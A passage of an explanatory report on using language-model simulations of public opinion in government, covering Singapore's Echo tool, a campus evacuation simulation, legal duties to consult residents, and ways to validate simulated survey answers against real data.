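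An agency might answer the business owner by explaining more clearly what support employers will get and when. The critical intellectual's question is about the policy itself, so better wording won't answer it, and the communications team may need to pass it on to others in government.

GovTech's rule is that Echo produces "hypotheses, not conclusions". Its stated aim is sharper focus groups, with no reduction in conversations with the public.

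### What GovTech has shown so far

The wage-subsidy demonstration is GovTech's main evidence. The agency's article gives no usage figures and doesn't compare Echo's reactions with those of a real focus group discussing the same draft. Elsewhere in Singapore, NUS's *Computational Social Simulations for Aiding Policy Design* proposes to build simulations for policymakers and validate them with real data. It describes the effectiveness of such methods in policy work as unclear.

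The business owner's objections reflected concerns that employers had raised in earlier focus groups. This suggests that Echo can retrieve what is already in the transcripts, which would help an agency that has never seen them. It doesn't show that Echo can anticipate a new concern. The critical intellectual's question is more interesting, but an experienced colleague or an ordinary chatbot told to list objections might also have raised it.

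GovTech could test Echo with material it probably already has. It could take an announcement that went through focus groups, remove those transcripts from Echo, and run the original draft through the app. Two simple measures would then show how well it had done:

*share of real concerns found = concerns raised by both ÷ all concerns the focus groups raised*

*share of suggestions confirmed = concerns raised by both ÷ all concerns Echo raised*

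Suppose the focus groups raised 10 concerns and Echo generated 20, with 6 in common. Echo's list included 60% of the real concerns, and the focus groups confirmed 30% of its suggestions. The 14 unconfirmed suggestions take an officer a few minutes to read. The 4 missed concerns are more serious, because someone who has just read a list of 20 may assume it is complete. Running the same draft through a chatbot without personas would show how much the transcripts add.

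The British poster would make a poor test. It was widely reported, so a model may recognise the case from its training text.

### A simulated stadium, revised by the people who run it

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a longer collaboration that is documented in much more detail. From May 2024 to August 2025, the researchers worked with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five staff responsible for emergency planning and crisis communication. The team normally adjusted the previous year's plans using its own judgement and did not routinely use simulations.

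In their first version, which resembled Echo, 100 simulated students read official lockdown announcements, interpreted them and passed messages to one another. The staff were worried about misinformation but doubted the results because they couldn't compare them with real conversations, some of which take place in private online channels. So the researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch a real crowd.

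| Version | Simulated people | What the staff or the real event showed |
|---|---|---|
| Online messages | 100 | Nobody could check the conversations |
| Simplified stadium | 500 | It lacked aisles, bottlenecks, accessibility needs, volunteer coordinators and realistic announcements |
| More realistic stadium | 3,000 | It lacked graduates' families and friends, who were more than half of the real crowd |
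| Full ceremony | about 13,000 | The staff judged its routine crowd movements realistic |

In the final version, GPT-4.1 generated each simulated person's destination and group-chat messages, while conventional rules controlled walking and avoiding collisions. The simulated people received official announcements and information about conditions around them, and exchanged messages with friends or relatives. Of the 2,928 simulated students in the main group, 2,000 came with one to eight guests, 800 came with friends and 128 came alone.

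The simulation's early mistakes prompted staff to raise things they already knew but hadn't mentioned in the first interviews. One specialist saw everyone moving at the same speed and asked about disabled people who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate might have at least two relatives in the crowd.

### What the university changed

In late April 2025, the 3,000-person version showed students colliding on their way to distant exits, well before they reached the gates. The staff used recordings of it to train volunteers for the May ceremony.

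That version still left out the families. At the real ceremony, the worst congestion was near the family seating, where graduates went to find their relatives. The university had trained volunteers with a simulation that omitted more than half the crowd and the main cause of the worst congestion. The researchers discovered this within weeks because they observed the ceremony.

After adding the families, they used the simulation in August to compare possible changes. They measured how long it took 80% of the crowd to leave, the threshold the staff already used. In a simulated severe-weather evacuation, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23%. Moving the coordinators, one of the main changes the staff had first considered, made little difference. One specialist suggested an exit behind the stage, but it did less well than the north-west exit, and the team dropped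 the idea.

The university adopted two changes to its procedures. It would train coordinators to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affected only part of the stadium, and it would vary the instructions by type of emergency. The proposal for a new exit went to a formal feasibility review.

The staff trusted the final version largely because its routine exit matched what they had seen at the ceremony, including the roughly 20 minutes it took. But the researchers had redesigned the simulation after watching that same ceremony, so they were partly testing it against information they had used to build it. Comparing it with the next year's ceremony would have been a fairer test.

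A routine exit is also a weak test of the language model's part of the work, because it mainly tests the stadium layout, the walking rules and whether people look for their relatives. Nobody could check how the simulated crowd reacted to a bomb threat. The 23% improvement may come mostly from the exit's position near a major bottleneck, in which case a conventional crowd model might have found it without a language model. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with conventional models to future work, and acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes would make people safer in a real emergency.

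### Three lessons, and how far they apply to Echo

Li and colleagues first advise builders to start with a situation that officials can check. The staff came to trust the simulation on ordinary exits and only then used it for emergencies. This is a sensible way to begin, but accuracy on routine exits is weak evidence that the simulation will be accurate about a panic. The researchers warn that people may overlook errors and biases as their trust grows.

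They also recommend showing officials imperfect early versions and asking what is missing, since people often notice an omission they wouldn't have thought to mention. An Echo officer could do the same by asking focus-group moderators which reactions are missing from the personas' responses.

The remaining lesson is to develop the simulation and the procedures together, concentrating on decisions the officials can make themselves. The university team could change its volunteer training, but the local police take over in a bomb threat, so some possible improvements were outside the team's control. Echo's users face a similar limit when a persona objects to the policy itself and they can change only the announcement.

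GovTech is better placed to check simulated reactions than the university was, because it has focus-group transcripts. University staff rejected the first campus simulation because they had no record of how people had responded to earlier messages.

### When a simulated focus group is acceptable

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose conditions for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. The first is that the method should suit the party's purpose. A party that wants to see how people form and justify their views in conversation needs a live group led by a person, however good the simulation is. A simulation may help if the party wants to compare messages or look for weaknesses in them.

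How much a simulation may help depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how closely the personas are based on real people.

| Stakes | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | Brainstorming | Generic personas or, better, personas built from real data |
| Limited and fairly reversible decisions | Drafting answers to common questions | Personas built from real data, possibly corrected with a quick check on people |
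| High | Paid advertising or targeting | Personas corrected with people, and evidence from live groups or experiments before release |

Echo's purpose fits message testing, and because it uses transcripts, it ranks above a chatbot that invents a persona. An officer could therefore use it freely to improve a first draft. The conditions are less clear for a limited decision, such as rewording a page of common questions. The general rule allows personas like Echo's at this level, but in the paper's campaign example they are not enough, and the party holds three live focus groups.

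A national Budget announcement belongs in the last row because it reaches almost everyone and a mistake in it is hard to take back. Echo could help an agency decide what to ask focus groups about the wage subsidy, but its results would not justify publishing the announcement without holding those groups.

GovTech says the stakes are higher in a multiracial and multireligious society, where a sentence that reassures one community may sound dismissive to another. Officers also need to be most cautious with Echo here. Novelli and colleagues insist on live groups for much the same task, finding out what a phrase means to a community. The study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models asked to speak for several identity groups sounded more like outsiders guessing. A persona's objection can give an officer a reason to ask people in that community, but a lack of objections doesn't show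 that the phrase is safe.

Red teams also need to find unusual reactions. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli says that language models reproduce average behaviour well but are poor at reproducing outliers, who can influence other people and shift political opinion. Running the simulation again may not help much. Novelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which simulated focus groups repeated themselves and soon stopped producing new ideas.

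These conditions are a reasoned judgement based on earlier studies. Nobody has yet shown that parties or agencies that follow them make better decisions.

### How a rehearsal could replace the fieldwork

In a commentary published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies expect organisations that can simulate public reactions to be tempted to hold fewer interviews and focus groups and spend less time on the ground. A tool meant to support public understanding then "slowly becomes a shortcut around it". They discuss simulated opinion in general and do not mention Echo.

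Pereira and Xing accept that AI can flag concerns early. But people often reveal what matters to them only when somebody asks a follow-up question, and a person may support a policy while doubting that the government will carry it out well. They also ask how citizens would feel if officials told them that a model had predicted their views, so nobody had needed to ask.

GovTech built Echo because officers often know that a message needs testing but lack the time or money to test every version. The same pressure could lead them to use it as a shortcut. In a busy week, an officer might run a draft through Echo, fix two problems and cancel the focus group because the draft now looks fine. The officer would then be using Echo to predict public reaction, despite the rule about treating its results as hypotheses. If the announcement caused no trouble, cancelling the next focus group would be easier.

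*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation is slower or more expensive, or because real people are more resistant. A persona that objects to a wage subsidy can't contact a journalist or organise other employers, as a real employer could.

Novelli and colleagues add that campaign staff can lose the skill of listening. Staff who rarely run live groups get less practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, or at noticing when a silence matters. They can't quickly recover that skill when an important decision requires it.

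One objection is that people have made similar complaints about calculators and satellite navigation. Novelli and colleagues reply that interpreting a conversation takes judgement, which depends on sustained practice. A second objection is that an organisation can keep its experienced researchers, but this won't help if nobody consults them. Novelli and colleagues are more receptive to the argument that simulation could benefit parties that have never done such research. Echo could likewise benefit a small agency that would otherwise do no testing.

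The warning remains a prediction, since neither Pereira and Xing nor Novelli and colleagues present figures from an agency or party that cut its fieldwork after adopting simulation. Echo has a particular weakness, though, because its personas depend on focus groups. If agencies held fewer focus groups, the transcripts would get older and the personas would keep raising concerns from past years. Agencies would also have fewer new discussions to check the personas against.

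Even if agencies hold as many focus groups as before, they could learn less from them. A session usually lasts no more than two hours, so if officers spend that time on questions suggested by Echo, participants have less opportunity to raise something that neither the officers nor the personas had considered. Future personas built from those transcripts would lack the same points. Moderators could reduce this risk by asking for open reactions to the draft before introducing any of Echo's questions.

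### Which safeguards exist

Pereira and Xing, in principles close to GovTech's, propose that agencies use AI to support engagement with people and treat its output as a starting point. A busy officer could still cancel a focus group despite these principles, so an agency also needs procedures. Novelli and colleagues suggest several, including written records, separate teams to commission and interpret a simulation, and someone with the power to demand live groups. The table adds two safeguards against the risk of simulations replacing fieldwork.

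| Safeguard | Echo, as GovTech describes it | Campus simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with real people | No published comparison | Yes, with one routine ceremony |
| Guaranteed contact with the public | A stated aim, with no minimum number of focus groups | The ceremony takes place every year |
| Record of how officials used the results | None described | Yes, in the team's reports after events |
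| Separate people to interpret the results | None described; officers test drafts themselves | No; the researchers and staff worked closely together |
| Someone who can demand live research | None described | None described |

The campus project is better protected against mistakes, partly by luck. Thousands of people leave the stadium every year with or without a simulation, so staff get a regular chance to notice errors. A focus group happens only if someone pays for it, and it is easiest to cut where the law doesn't require consultation.

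Separating the teams would have a drawback. Li and colleagues found that the university adopted changes most easily when the people interpreting the simulation could also change the procedures, though those people may have an interest in defending a tool they helped to build. With a separate team, Echo would probably lose most of its speed on everyday drafts. For a Budget announcement, someone outside the drafting team could reasonably read the results and decide whether the focus groups had covered enough.

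GovTech could protect fieldwork more directly by setting a minimum number of focus groups and retiring personas when their transcripts reach a certain age. It could also pick some drafts at random for live testing, including ones Echo's personas had accepted without complaint. Otherwise agencies would mostly test the drafts Echo had flagged and would rarely discover what it had missed.

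## Simulated town halls and the duty to consult

An English council that closes libraries without properly consulting residents may have to defend the closures in court, whereas an agency can usually cancel a focus group without breaking the law. In *Reading a Town Hall Before It Happens*, Synthetic Users, a company that sells simulated participants for product research, proposes simulating how a community would react to a rezoning, a fare rise or a library closure before anyone holds a meeting.

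The builder creates a synthetic population for the affected area and gives it a plain description of the proposal. The builder asks each synthetic respondent whether they support the proposal and what their biggest concern is, then presents the strongest counter-argument and asks again. In the company's example, an imaginary transit agency proposes raising its fare from $2.75 to $3.25, and the counter-argument is a discount scheme for low-income pass holders.

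| Simulated riders | Support before | Support after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily commuters | 31% | 44% | +13 |
| Occasional riders | 52% | 58% | +6 |
| Low-income pass holders | 12% | 19% | +7 |

The company's commentary says that pass holders' support changed the least, but in its own figures occasional riders' support changed the least. The commentary also concludes that pass holders doubt the discount will ever arrive, rather than object to the price. The company acknowledges that the numbers are invented, so the example is not evidence about real riders.

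*Synthetic Users* says that officials should use the simulation to prepare for the meeting, not to replace it, so that they arrive knowing which concerns matter and which arguments change people's minds. Its best argument, which has good evidence behind it, is that the people who come to meetings are an "intense minority", while others who would be affected may be working a second shift.

### Who speaks at a planning meeting

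For *Who Participates in Local Government* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. They listed everyone who spoke about a development of more than one home, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59 | 51 |
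| Years registered at their address | 17 | 12 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

The voter file doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for one town, Arlington. Renters were 39% of its population but 22% of its speakers.

Across all the towns, 63% of comments opposed the new housing and 15% supported it. In a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. If the towns had favoured the actual projects by the same margin, opponents would have made about five and a half times as many comments per head as supporters (63 ÷ 14.6 × 56 ÷ 44). The true ratio is probably lower, because people can favour affordable housing in principle and still oppose it near their own home, as Cai and colleagues' respondents often did.

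Among those who spoke, age and gender did not predict opposition, so a chair who balanced the speakers on both would still hear mostly from opponents. Einstein and colleagues think opponents dominate mainly because a new building burdens a few neighbours, who have good reason to turn up, while its benefits are spread thinly across many people. Some of the people who would benefit most don't live in the town yet, so a simulation that matched the town's census would leave them out too.

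Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, found a similar pattern in transcripts of more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a meeting in a given year. Sixty-two percent of speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters. The gap in home ownership was smaller, with 74% of speakers owning homes compared with 70% of other registered voters. So Synthetic Users is right that a meeting is a poor sample of the community.

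### What accuracy would leave out

No simulated residents tested so far have come close to reproducing a real community. Even if a simulation let a council predict exactly how residents would answer every question, the council could still have reasons to consult them.

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including Synthetic Users' product. Fourteen promised greater speed, eight promised lower costs and eight promised more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may reduce errors and represent minority views more faithfully. But they argue that the main problem would remain, because participation is also supposed to give people some power over the result, and a substitute leaves that power with whoever runs the model.

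They write about research and technology development, but take this idea of participation from a classic article about planning. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) used examples from US urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes to rank forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. The ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, with consultation fourth from the bottom. Arnstein calls consultation a form of "tokenism" because people can speak but have no power to make officials listen.

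A simulated town hall doesn't reach even the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, since no resident hears or says anything. But Arnstein also calls attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings a "sham" when officials use them alone. The ladder ranks only power, so a committee of long-established homeowners with full control over zoning would be near the top even if it blocked every new flat. Looking separately at what residents do when a council consults them helps to show what a simulation would lose.

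### Facts that residents bring

At one of the Massachusetts meetings, a Newburyport woman told officials that Boyd Drive already flooded and that nobody had assessed how the project would affect existing homes. A man in Reading named a road where a couple of homes had water problems and doubted that the developer's rain gardens would work. An engineer in Andover criticised the developer's traffic and stormwater studies. Almost 15% of the opposing comments mentioned flooding, and many gave specific cases.

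A language model could easily predict that neighbours will worry about flooding. But it can't identify a wet basement that nobody has written about, and any street a synthetic resident names may be invented. Synthetic Users' example includes a similar invention, in which a synthetic pass holder doubts the discount because they have "heard 'reduced fare program' before". No real rider had heard this, and an agency that took the remark seriously could waste time looking for a broken promise it never made.

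Supporters can reply that a builder could give the model flood records, complaints and bus timetables, and that residents don't supply facts neutrally. A Foxborough man commissioned his own traffic study, for example, but such studies typically cost thousands of dollars, which few renters could afford. Both points are fair, and this argument for consultation will weaken as councils put more local records into their models. It will still partly hold, because some of what residents know isn't in any record until they tell someone.

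### Deals that need two sides

People also change their minds at meetings, and Synthetic Users tries to simulate this by showing its respondents a counter-argument. Torkayesh and colleagues' simulated Germans became more supportive of a car policy without any outside events, which is a reason to doubt simulated changes of mind. Even a perfect forecast of which compromise residents would accept would not mean that they had agreed to it.

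In 2014 a judge ruled against Lincolnshire's plan to cut its 44 static libraries to 15. The Law Gazette reports that one reason was a valid expression of interest under the "community right to challenge", a law that lets local groups offer to take over a council service. A simulation might have predicted such an offer, but a council needs a real organisation to run the libraries.

Bargaining may be less common than this example suggests. Martin and Venugopal found that 87% of California council votes were unanimous, so public comments can rarely have split a council. But the comments may still have led councillors to change a proposal before they voted on it.

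### Objecting and holding officials to account

The High Court's *WX and Connolly v Northamptonshire County Council* (2018) describes a real consultation on library closures. In October 2017 the council, which was close to running out of money, asked residents about three options for its 36 libraries:

- Option 1 kept 15 libraries and invited communities to run the other 21.
- Option 2 kept the same 15 and offered no such scheme.
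- Option 3 kept only the eight largest.

The council received 5,255 responses. Many residents backed keeping every library, an "option 4" that the council had not offered. They suggested sharing buildings, shortening opening hours and using more volunteers. They also pointed out that cuts to bus subsidies would make the remaining libraries harder to reach. Option 1 was the most popular of the council's three options, apparently because people thought it was the least bad.

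Asking simulated residents only to choose among the three options would have shown the support for option 1 but missed the campaign against all of them. Asking an open question, as Synthetic Users proposes, would probably have shown that people wanted to keep their libraries, and might even have suggested the problem with buses. So most of what real residents said may have been predictable.

A young child, acting through her mother, and a founding member of a residents' association took the council to court over the library closures, which simulated residents could not have done. The judge ruled that the closures were unlawful. *Northamptonshire library closures ruled 'unlawful'* (Eichler, 2018) reports that one reason was the council's failure to consider the results of its own consultation. Agnew and colleagues make a similar point about research participants, who can refuse, withdraw,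 complain or tell a journalist about something unethical. A language model standing in for them will do none of these things on their behalf.

Residents could still vote, protest and sue after a simulated consultation, but they can use those rights in time only if they know about the plan, and a consultation is often how they find out. A council that had only run a simulation could announce the closures after making its decision, when residents would have much less chance of changing it.

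Consent is a simpler case. A pollster who can predict someone's vote perfectly still may not fill in their ballot paper.

### A claim to be heard in the minority

Even if most of the county supported closing a library, the closure would badly affect some people, such as a wheelchair user who can reach that library but not the next one. An accurate simulation might include such a person, but the overall level of support would hardly change.

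In *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* (2014), the UK Supreme Court gave three purposes for fair consultation. It tends to produce better decisions because officials receive relevant information and test it, it avoids the sense of injustice people would otherwise feel, and it reflects the democratic principle. A very good simulation could partly serve the first purpose. It can't serve the second, because a wheelchair user, for example, would learn that officials had consulted a model of somebody like them. It can't serve the third either, because no member of the public takes part.

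The judges in that case gave slightly different reasons why the council had to consult. Lord Wilson stressed fairness to the people affected, while Lord Reed stressed the public's participation in the council's decision. A simulated consultation is defective on either view because real members of the public don't take part.

The best reply is that absent people's interests count too. A right to be heard mostly benefits those with the time and confidence to use it, and the Massachusetts figures show how one-sided the result can be. A simulation at least reminds officials of the people who didn't take part. But a renter who has never seen their synthetic counterpart can't correct it. Agnew and colleagues suggest that people should help set the agenda for any such project, monitor their simulated substitutes and be able to object to them. That would answer part of the criticism, but the council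 would still have to consult real people.

eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) also separates accuracy from legitimacy, and concludes that synthetic publics must not replace public input that the law requires. That leaves the question of what the law does require.

### The Gunning principles and the library

English law has no general duty to consult. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), the Court of Appeal listed three situations in which a public body must consult: Parliament has required it, the body has created an expectation of consultation through a promise or consistent past practice, or failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

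Councils have practical reasons to assume that they must consult on changes to library services. The High Court noted that a minister who investigates a complaint about a library service will expect the council to show that it consulted local communities. Libraries Connected, which issues guidance to councils on these changes, warns that poor consultation could lead to a court case or government intervention.

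The standards for a proper consultation come from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Most parents received a short document on June 4 or 5 and had to reply by June 15. The judge found the document misleading and the time to reply unreasonably short. The parents' barrister had proposed four requirements, which higher courts later adopted. The table applies these requirements to a council that replaces its library consultation with a simulation.

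| Requirement | What the council could do | What library users would get |
|---|---|---|
| Consult while the plan is still at a formative stage | Run the simulation as early as it likes | No chance to influence the plan |
| Give enough reasons for an intelligent response | Put the costs and options in the prompt | No explanation |
| Allow adequate time to respond | Finish in an afternoon | No opportunity to respond |
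| Take the results conscientiously into account | Read the output carefully | No views of their own in the results |

The simulation would almost certainly fail. In *Coughlan*, an earlier case, the Court of Appeal held that the authority must tell people with a potential interest what it proposes and why, in enough detail for them to respond intelligently. Officials can prompt a model without telling those people anything. None of these cases involved simulated residents, so this conclusion applies existing principles to a new situation. More accurate software wouldn't change the conclusion, because none of the four requirements concerns how well officials can predict people's views.

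The *Eveleigh* judgment also shows when a council is free to simulate. The government had asked disabled people to complete a 67-page survey before it wrote a national disability strategy, and some of them argued that this was an unlawful consultation. The court disagreed, holding that the *Gunning* requirements apply when a public body proposes a specific decision likely to affect particular people directly, and that no such proposal existed at the time of the survey. If even a survey of real people was not a consultation, a council could surely run a simulation while it was still looking for ideas, but the requirements would apply once it proposed to close 21 named libraries.

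The court looked at the substance of the exercise and gave no weight to the government's repeated use of the word "consultation". A simulation therefore wouldn't count as a consultation just because a council called it one.

A council may be able to use a simulation instead of consulting people if no law, promise, past practice or obvious unfairness obliges it to consult, as might be the case for a small change to opening hours. The Court of Appeal declined to decide whether the *Gunning* requirements bind a public body that consults voluntarily.

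A council that runs both a simulation and a real consultation has to be careful how it combines them. If it dismissed 5,000 objections because a model predicted that most residents were content, a judge might well ask whether it had considered them conscientiously. If it chose to close particular libraries because the model predicted little opposition to closing them, it would probably have to say so when giving its reasons. Relying on the model could be especially risky for vulnerable groups, because simulations often get their views wrong. Eichler reports that in the Northamptonshire case the council had also failed in its equality duties towards vulnerable people.

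### American rules and environmental decisions

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies only to federal agencies, so state and local law would govern a town's library closure. For most new federal regulations, the Act requires an agency to publish a notice of its proposal and give "interested persons" a chance to submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must then consider these submissions and explain the basis for the final rule. Courts also expect it to respond to significant comments.

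The Act defines a "person" to include individuals, companies and other organisations. A synthetic respondent is none of these, and simulating one gives no real person an opportunity to comment. An agency could try to claim the exception for cases where notice and comment are "unnecessary" by arguing that it already knew what people would say. That argument would be weak, because the exception is mainly for minor changes in which the public has little interest.

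An agency could still use a simulation as evidence for its proposal. It would then probably have to disclose the method, since courts have often required agencies to reveal the technical studies they rely on. Disclosure would let commenters challenge the prompts used in the simulation.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives the public rights to information, participation and justice in environmental matters. The UK, the EU and most European countries have joined it, but the United States has not. It could apply to a large road or waste plant and to some environmental plans, but would not normally apply to a library closure.

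For projects the treaty covers, authorities must inform the people concerned early, while all options are still open. They must allow reasonable time to take part, accept comments in writing or at a hearing, take due account of the outcome and give reasons for the decision. The treaty defines the public as "natural or legal persons" and their associations, which means human beings and bodies such as companies and charities. A simulated hearing on a waste plant would therefore fail for much the same reason as a simulated library consultation.

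Neither text forbids simulation as preparation, and businesses can use it too. Artificial Societies sells simulated regulators, civil servants and "affected publics" to companies that want to test a response before submitting it to a consultation. This could give organisations with money an even greater advantage in formal consultation, as the privately funded traffic study in Foxborough did on a small scale.

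### Better ways to reach people who stay at home

Making public meetings easier to attend doesn't seem to be enough to make them representative. During the pandemic, 96 of the 115 California cities studied let people speak by video or telephone, and 61 of them later stopped, at different times. Martin and Venugopal found that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who spoke.

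Random selection deals with unrepresentative attendance more directly, because the organiser chooses whom to invite. To consult on library closures, a council could write to 10,000 randomly chosen households. If 300 people volunteered, it could draw a panel of 50 that matched the county on age, housing, district and initial opinion of the closures. The panel would hear from librarians, accountants and campaigners, question them, and make recommendations. The council would pay for members' time and childcare, so that someone who works a second shift could take part.

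The 9,700 households that did not reply may still differ from the 300 that did. *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, a commentary by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, suggests that organisers could address this sort of problem by comparing recruitment rules in a simulated community. They could see, for example, whether a purely random draw would lose too many people from minority groups. The commentary reports no results from such a test. Simulating recruitment is a more modest use than simulating the verdict, and the commentary states that its aim is not to replace real participants.

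| Method | Does it reduce self-selection? | Does it bring in new local facts? | Can people object or bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open meeting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open meeting with remote access | Not clearly | Yes | Yes |
| Survey of a random sample | Mostly | A few, if it has open questions | Hardly |
| Randomly selected panel | Mostly | Some | Yes, but only its members |
| Simulation | Only if it is accurate | No reliable ones | No |

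A random panel can't replace an open consultation either, because it would include very few of the people most affected. In Northamptonshire, about 19% of active library users had not visited any of the 15 libraries that options 1 and 2 would have kept. If a third of the county's residents were active users, a panel of 50 would include about three of them, and everyone else who depended on a threatened library would have no say.

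A council could instead use a random survey to estimate how many people oppose the library closures, and a panel to weigh the options. An open consultation would let anyone affected raise a problem or offer to run a branch. Councillors could then better judge how much weight to give a crowded meeting. They could see that most of the county accepted a closure and still change the plan because a few people had shown they could not reach another library.

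## Testing and correcting simulated opinion with real survey data

A council that surveys a random sample of residents can use their answers both to learn what residents think and to measure how accurately a simulation predicts it. If the council knows the size of the simulation's error, it may be able to subtract that error from the simulated results. Researchers have proposed procedures for both checking and correcting simulations, all of which start with answers from real people.

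### Predicting a group's next answer

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, has proposed a standard test of whether a model can represent different groups. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* takes its real answers from Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI. These take place every two months with people from more than 70 countries, according to Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director. The test has three steps:

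1. **Context.** The tester gives the model a group's demographics and some of its real answers. In CIP's example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25. Of these, 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters.
2. **Challenge.** The tester asks how the same group answered a question the model hasn't been shown, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. The model must give a percentage for every possible answer.
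3. **Score.** The tester compares the predicted percentages with the real ones.

CIP wants to use the scores to judge how accurate a model is, whether its predictions improve when it receives new information about a group, and whether it is equally accurate for all groups. CIP's announcement gives no scoring formula. One simple option is the share of answers in the wrong place, as calculated for Verasight's THESEUS.

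CIP describes the framework as a pilot and plans a leaderboard of models, but the announcement reports no scores. Future scores will be hard to interpret for narrow groups. About 1,000 people answered the questions that Agnew reports on, or roughly 15 per country. Even a random sample of 15 would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so sampling error alone could make a perfect prediction look bad or a poor one look good.

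The scores will also need a baseline. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, predicting the same average answer for every group usually worked at least as well as using a language model. A high score on the chatbot question would mean little if the worldwide average predicted the young women's answers just as well.

The framework uses "digital twin" to mean a model that stands in for a whole group, not an individual. Estimating a group's percentages is usually easier than simulating each person's answers. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real percentages for US attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.01 to 0.02 when models gave a probability for each answer, and 0.06 to 0.09 when they picked one answer per person. A model could therefore do well on CIP's test but badly when simulating 1,000 individual residents, so a council needs to test the set-up it plans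 to use.

### Four criteria from the pollsters' association

The AAPOR task force that wrote the disclosure rules for AI in surveys also proposed four criteria for judging whether an AI tool is good enough for a particular job. Rothschild and colleagues apply them to everything from translation to interviewing. For simulated residents, they come down to checks like these:

| Criterion | Question to answer | Example of a check |
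|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do the answers resemble those of real people in this population? | Look for answer options that don't exist and for contradictions, such as a 65-year-old woman taking birth control pills |
| Performance | How accurate are the answers for this task? | Compare them with new answers from the same population |
| Sensitivity | Would a reasonable change in the set-up alter the conclusion? | Reword the prompt, or use another model |
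| Reliability | Does the same set-up give the same result later? | Rerun a fixed set of personas at intervals |

The task force advises researchers to choose their accuracy measures and acceptable limits before they start using a tool. Otherwise, a team that has already paid for a simulation can see an error of 9 points and then set the limit at 10. The task force also advises researchers not to use a tool in any serious analysis until it has met the standards for validity and performance.

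A second model is a poor substitute for real people in judging simulated opinion, because models tend to prefer text written by other models. A tool that passes a test once may also fail it later. Rothschild and colleagues describe how, within a year, models went from giving the typical answer for a demographic group every time to giving varied answers. A council that simulated its residents before and after such a change might wrongly conclude that the city had become more divided.

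The criteria deliberately contain no pass marks because the task force thinks the right standard depends on the job. That is sensible, but a council that measures all four things carefully must still decide for itself how much error is too much.

### Simple predictions to beat

One standard a council can apply without much argument is that the simulation should do better than a method that costs almost nothing, such as a lookup table of typical answers. None of the language models that Chen and colleagues tested could beat their table. The researchers built it from half of the real respondents and used people from the other half for scoring. If too few people matched someone's demographics, the table fell back on a broader group, and then on everyone.

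Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did even better than the table on US attitudes, getting 62.2% of answers right compared with 58.9%. The language models didn't come out ahead even when near misses got partial credit. The comparison was uneven because the table was built from thousands of similar people's answers, while the language models had not seen these respondents' answers. But a council with its own survey could build the same kind of table.

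Chen and colleagues also suggest checking the conclusions an official would draw about groups. One check is to count invented divisions, where real groups differ by 10 points or less but simulated ones differ by 25 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced such divisions in 28% of the international comparisons, and two other models did so in up to 41%. When the question was whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74.

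Comparing a language model with simple methods can also show how many interviews it is worth. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calls this the equivalent sample size, the amount of real data a conventional algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an example using Americans' ratings of their own health. GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at about 0.44 with the real answers, while a conventional method reached 0.33 after learning from 100 people and 0.46 after learning from 1,000. The model was worth nearly 1,000 interviews on this question. Self-rated health is unusually predictable, though, and most opinions would give a lower figure.

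### Checking whole people

All of these checks deal with one question at a time, so they can't detect unrealistic combinations of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko use two ratios to test for such combinations.

They start by measuring how different two people are. If two people give different answers to 2 out of 10 yes/no questions, the distance between them is 0.2. They then find each real person's nearest synthetic person and compare that distance with the distance to the nearest other real person:

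*coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest synthetic person ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person*

The coverage gap is a ratio of two 95th-percentile distances, so it depends on the people who are hardest to match. A second sample of real people would score about 1. If 95% of residents are within 0.2 of another resident, and 95% are within 0.3 of a synthetic resident, the coverage gap is 1.5.

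The off-support ratio measures the opposite direction, from synthetic people to the nearest real one. A figure well above 1 means that the simulation contains people unlike anyone in the survey. These are some of the results for the American National Election Studies:

| | Coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|
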